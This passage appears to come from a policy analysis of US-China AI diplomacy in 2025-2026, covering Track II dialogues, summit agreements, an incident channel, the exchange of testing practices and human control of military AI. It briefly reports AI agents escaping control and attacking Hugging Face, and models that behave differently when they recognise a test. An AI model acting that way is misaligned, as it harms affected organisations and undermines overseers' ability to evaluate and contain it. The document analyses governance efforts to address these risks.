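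Meetings continue, many of them in China. In July 2025, AIGI, CISS, I-AIIG and others co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai on AI emergencies. That October, former officials and experts from the United States and China met in Beijing to discuss semiconductors and other subjects, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum visited Fudan. One would expect this if Americans could visit China more easily than Chinese experts could visit the United States, though Chinese institutes also have an obvious interest in hosting.

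Xiao recommends meetings online or in third countries. Video calls need no visas and are much cheaper, but they would not include the dinners that the Brookings–Tsinghua group found so useful.

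## The 2026 government talks between the United States and China

While Chinese and American scholars were finding it harder to meet, their governments resumed talks on AI. Between May and November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met three times, set up an official dialogue on AI and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Researchers had already proposed some version of every item on the official agenda. But presidents and trade negotiators ran the talks, and the public accounts of them mention no researchers.

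| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva | American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agreed to start again |
| 20 September 2026 | New York | Trade negotiators held a first exchange on AI |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions |

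### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The Geneva talks of 2024 had no second round. Trump went to Beijing in 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The two governments also agreed to new talks on AI safety, but Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported in July that officials had announced few details about them. The introduction to a Stanford forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

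The first exchange took place on 20 September in New York, during the eighth round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and has only one sentence on AI. According to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* ("Bessent says China and US will meet again on AI safety in Shenzhen in two months"), Bessent told CNBC that he wanted protocols for the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and non-state actors who use AI for cyberattacks.

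Xi's state visit to Washington began three days later. The governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used only "AI".

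Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, whereas Trump uses it for AI in general. An "SI incident" could therefore mean any serious AI accident or only one involving the most powerful systems. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what would justify using the channel and what each government would have to tell the other.

On 10 November Bessent said he hoped that at the next meeting the two countries would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

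Trump and Xi then met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese version was vaguer. Xinhua's Russian-language report said that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and to keep AI under human control at all times, but that sentence does not mention weapons. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

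It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would discuss AI in Shenzhen, so they may have counted those talks as the next round. On 24 November, though, Caixin was still reporting that the next dialogue was due that month.

### Trade negotiators in charge

The talks went through the US Treasury and China's trade negotiators, although other departments in both governments are formally responsible for AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry, which placed the September exchange under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". The talks probably took this route because the trade negotiators were already meeting regularly and had the presidents' attention.

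The choice probably affected the agenda. Trade officials can agree to warn each other about accidents or compare how companies test their products without discussing either country's weapons programmes. Bessent also treated AI accidents partly as a matter of corporate responsibility. When AI agents got out of control and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for open AI tools, he blamed OpenAI's management rather than the agents, and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

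Military AI fits less well in a trade channel. In September the two governments separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But it was the treasury secretary who announced the Shenzhen understanding on military operations, in an interview with a business broadcaster.

AI was also only one of many subjects at the meetings. The September summit covered tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods, Chinese purchases of American coal and a two-month extension of the trade truce. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily stop too, as the military talks did during the 2022 dispute over Taiwan. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact and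 crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

Bessent could not offer China the end to American export controls that its delegation had wanted in Geneva. The Commerce Department runs those controls, and Bessent had publicly described differences over chips with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. After Shenzhen, Bessent played down those differences.

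### Where the academics were

Xinhua's report on the New York talks names only He, Bessent and Greer. Press reports usually leave out advisers, so an academic may have helped to prepare either delegation. A Chinese professor's internal report to the vice-premier's office would be secret. But all the public evidence of academic involvement comes from other meetings.

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that she had joined several "very substantive" Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer. On 11 September, two weeks before Xi's visit, Miro Pluckebaum of AIGI and the retired general Jack Shanahan spoke on a panel at Johns Hopkins in Washington about what AI governance now requires. Hendrix (2026) published the discussion in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

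Bessent's speech of 10 November suggests that people who organise unofficial dialogues can get access to a treasury secretary. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' with China during APEC in Shenzhen") reported that he gave it at the 60th anniversary dinner of the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations, where the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. The committee is a non-profit that runs several Track II dialogues. Its incoming president, Sarah Beran, once used such talks to test the White House's ideas. Nothing suggests, however, that the committee wrote the agenda Bessent announced at the dinner.

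Two days later, Chinese universities and think tanks joined a senior Communist Party official in a political dialogue in Beijing with representatives of American political parties and business. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes a general conversation about the relationship and does not mention AI.

Much of the other academic work came after the decisions it discussed. Ten days after the Beijing summit, Fudan University's governance centre (2026) published a comment that credited the leaders with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework". On 6 October, after the presidents had agreed on the channel, Brookings held an event on practical next steps. It announced another for 23 November (*What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, 2026). These events may help officials later, but they cannot explain what Trump and Xi had already agreed.

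### The agenda beside the research

| Official item | Earlier proposals by researchers | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about AI incidents | RAND suggested talks on incident reporting; Qi Haotian of Peking University designed a hotline message | Cold War hotlines; recent AI hacking |
| Exchange of testing practice | Siddiqui and colleagues recommended talks on testing for dangerous abilities; Xiao Qian of CISS suggested comparing methods | Company and government testing since Bletchley |
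| Humans in military decisions | The Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed on human oversight of AI-enabled weapons | The 2024 nuclear statement; existing policy in both countries |

The incident-alert channel can be explained without the research. Berkowitz reported that some people compared it to a Cold War "red telephone", a precedent familiar to diplomats. There were also recent reasons to want one. Chow reported that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised high-level concern in both countries since April. The attack on Hugging Face showed that an accident could spread from one organisation to another without anybody ordering it. Bessent pressed for the channel in the talks before the summit.

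Research could be more useful for the details, which the governments have left open. Qi's standard message, published in August, is a possible answer to Berkowitz's question about what a notification should contain. If the two governments later adopted a form with the same fields, Qi could reasonably claim to have influenced it, but only after ruling out that both were based on the same earlier model, since hotline messages in other fields presumably contain similar facts.

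China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing" at the October event as an easier start. Each country would first share limited information, some of it already public, and add more over time. This would help with incident reporting, which is difficult because neither country wants to reveal its own accidents. The governments have so far avoided this problem by agreeing on a channel without publicly promising to disclose anything through it.

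On testing, Bessent's wording comes closest to the research, but this is weak evidence of influence. Governments had discussed tests for dangerous abilities since the Bletchley summit, and the leading companies already ran them. An official looking for a safe subject for a first conversation with China could have chosen testing without being influenced by the Oxford research.

The form of the exchange is slightly more suggestive of academic influence. Bucknall and colleagues had concluded that rivals take fewer risks when they agree on procedures than when they run tests together. Bessent spoke of sharing practices and did not mention joint tests. This is consistent with the researchers' advice, but a cautious negotiator would have taken the same approach without it.

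Researchers have more to contribute on testing methods. At the October event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment mentioned two problems that technical experts could discuss without binding either government. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and developers need closed environments, called sandboxes, that reliably contain a model while it runs. Few trade negotiators know much about either problem. A duty to test before release, the kind of rule Gilad Abiri wanted the next talks to cover, would be a larger step, because Bessent had promised only to compare what developers already do.

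James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, doubted that the governments were ready for anything like an arms control treaty. He said the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. He preferred to begin with standards, principles and guidelines.

**Military decisions.** The Shenzhen understanding extends the principle that Biden and Xi affirmed for nuclear weapons in 2024. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already agreed on human oversight of all AI-enabled weapons by early 2024, and Sun Chenghao of CISS had proposed in 2026 that governments consider extending the nuclear principle to other powerful weapons. The presidents could have drawn on these ideas, but they already had the nuclear principle and, if they wanted something to announce, could have extended it on their own.

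How far they widened it depends on which of Bessent's statements one uses. In the same interview, he said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first statement would cover a strike by a single drone, but the second probably would not.

"Involved" is also a weak word. Suppose a general orders an offensive and an AI system then chooses every target. A human was clearly involved in launching the operation, but the operation would fail the stricter definitions of human control in the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries. The governments have published no common definition since Shenzhen, so even if their negotiators read the glossaries, they seem to have left the problem for later.

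### Chips, copying and guardrails

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that China could buy under licence, and Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they built up their own suppliers. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting left the chip dispute unresolved.

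Scholars had not agreed on what to advise officials about chips. The Carnegie Endowment opposed easing chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, while Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong of Fudan criticised American restrictions. Experts on incident reporting promote a shared policy and so form something like one of Haas's epistemic communities, but American and Chinese experts on chips mostly disagree in the same way as their governments.

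Competition has also made concessions harder. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures cited by China Daily, the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores in early October, down from 9% in May. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who believes that will not want to sell China better chips, even if the two countries' scientists get on well.

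The argument over copying went much the same way. In the weeks before Xi's visit, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models and threatened sanctions. Distilling means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Beijing in turn accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook". The study by Siddiqui and colleagues could not have helped much, because it deliberately excluded topics too closely tied to existing disputes. Avoiding those topics was a sensible way to start a conversation, but the governments still had to deal with the disputes.

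Trump's position was probably the hardest limit. On the day he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is," according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). At that summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

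China says it wants more from international rules. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI, welcomed the dialogue but called for the UN to remain the main channel. NPR reported that American officials tend to worry about hacking and loss of control, while Chinese officials worry about the stability of their political system and making their own hardware.

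Universities and AI companies, both outsiders to the talks, failed with larger proposals. In mid-September, American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The proposal was poorly received in China, even though the companies have better access to the White House than professors do.

### Kennedy's vacuum

Scott Kennedy works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that runs its own Track II dialogues. In an interview NPR published two days before the New York talks, he said that the moment called for leadership but that he saw only "a vacuum". He thought unofficial talks could "buy time" and prepare for new engagements, but could not fill that vacuum or solve the biggest problems alone.

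The history of the agenda mostly supports him. Scholars had published proposals on testing and military AI by the spring of 2024, but the official talks still lapsed for two years, until the two presidents decided to resume them. Other experts describe the same dependence on leaders. Sacks wanted both governments to signal from the top that they needed to work together on safety. Chan said in October that the official dialogue mattered because it gave people in China a "green light from the top" to engage.

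David Edelman of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue said on the Brookings podcast in July that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question, so they rely on outside experts to suggest directions they might not think of themselves. His colleague Ryan Hass pointed out that Trump and Xi had announced the talks in May knowing that they would meet again in September, which created an expectation of progress within four months. On this view, the years of unofficial work were valuable because they had produced usable ideas by the time the presidents suddenly needed some.

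Kennedy would presumably accept much of that, since he also credits Track II with helping to prepare for official talks, so the difference is mainly one of emphasis. But if ready-made ideas had made a large difference, the September agreement would probably include some of their detail, such as what counts as an incident or who must answer the call. The governments agreed on little more than headings, which ministers could have written without outside help. Perhaps officials had not reached the details yet. They may also have preferred an agreement that obliged them to do nothing, in which case a better paper would not have helped.

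Edelman says Track II can never claim to have more access than official diplomats. He named terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons as a subject that might test the leaders' willingness to use what scholars had prepared. Experts from both countries were worried about it, he said, but he thought it "a pretty tall order" for Trump and Xi to discuss something so sensitive. In September, Bessent included runaway agents and hackers in his list of risks but did not specifically mention biology.

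Some former officials think the talks are worthwhile even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an Asia Society audience in July that talking gives Washington "visibility" into what China is doing with AI and where it succeeds and fails. China has the same reason to attend. Chu's argument is more self-interested than the ones most scholars make for dialogue, and it may be more persuasive in an administration that wants to win.

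### The December meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. By July, the United States had cut back the G20's own agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for that meeting, according to sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026).

The leaders may not spend much time on AI in Miami. The trade truce was due to end on 10 November, but they extended it by two months. The Miami meeting is therefore probably their last chance to settle the truce's future in person before it expires in January. They also have to finish the tariff cuts. Reuters's account of the unfinished business from Shenzhen covers the truce and the tariff cuts but does not mention AI.

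The two governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Sheehan had hoped that the November round would produce a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to discuss cross-border AI incidents, and Chan thought both were feasible. Officials could include the dialogue and the way to discuss incidents in the action plan, along with a definition of an incident.
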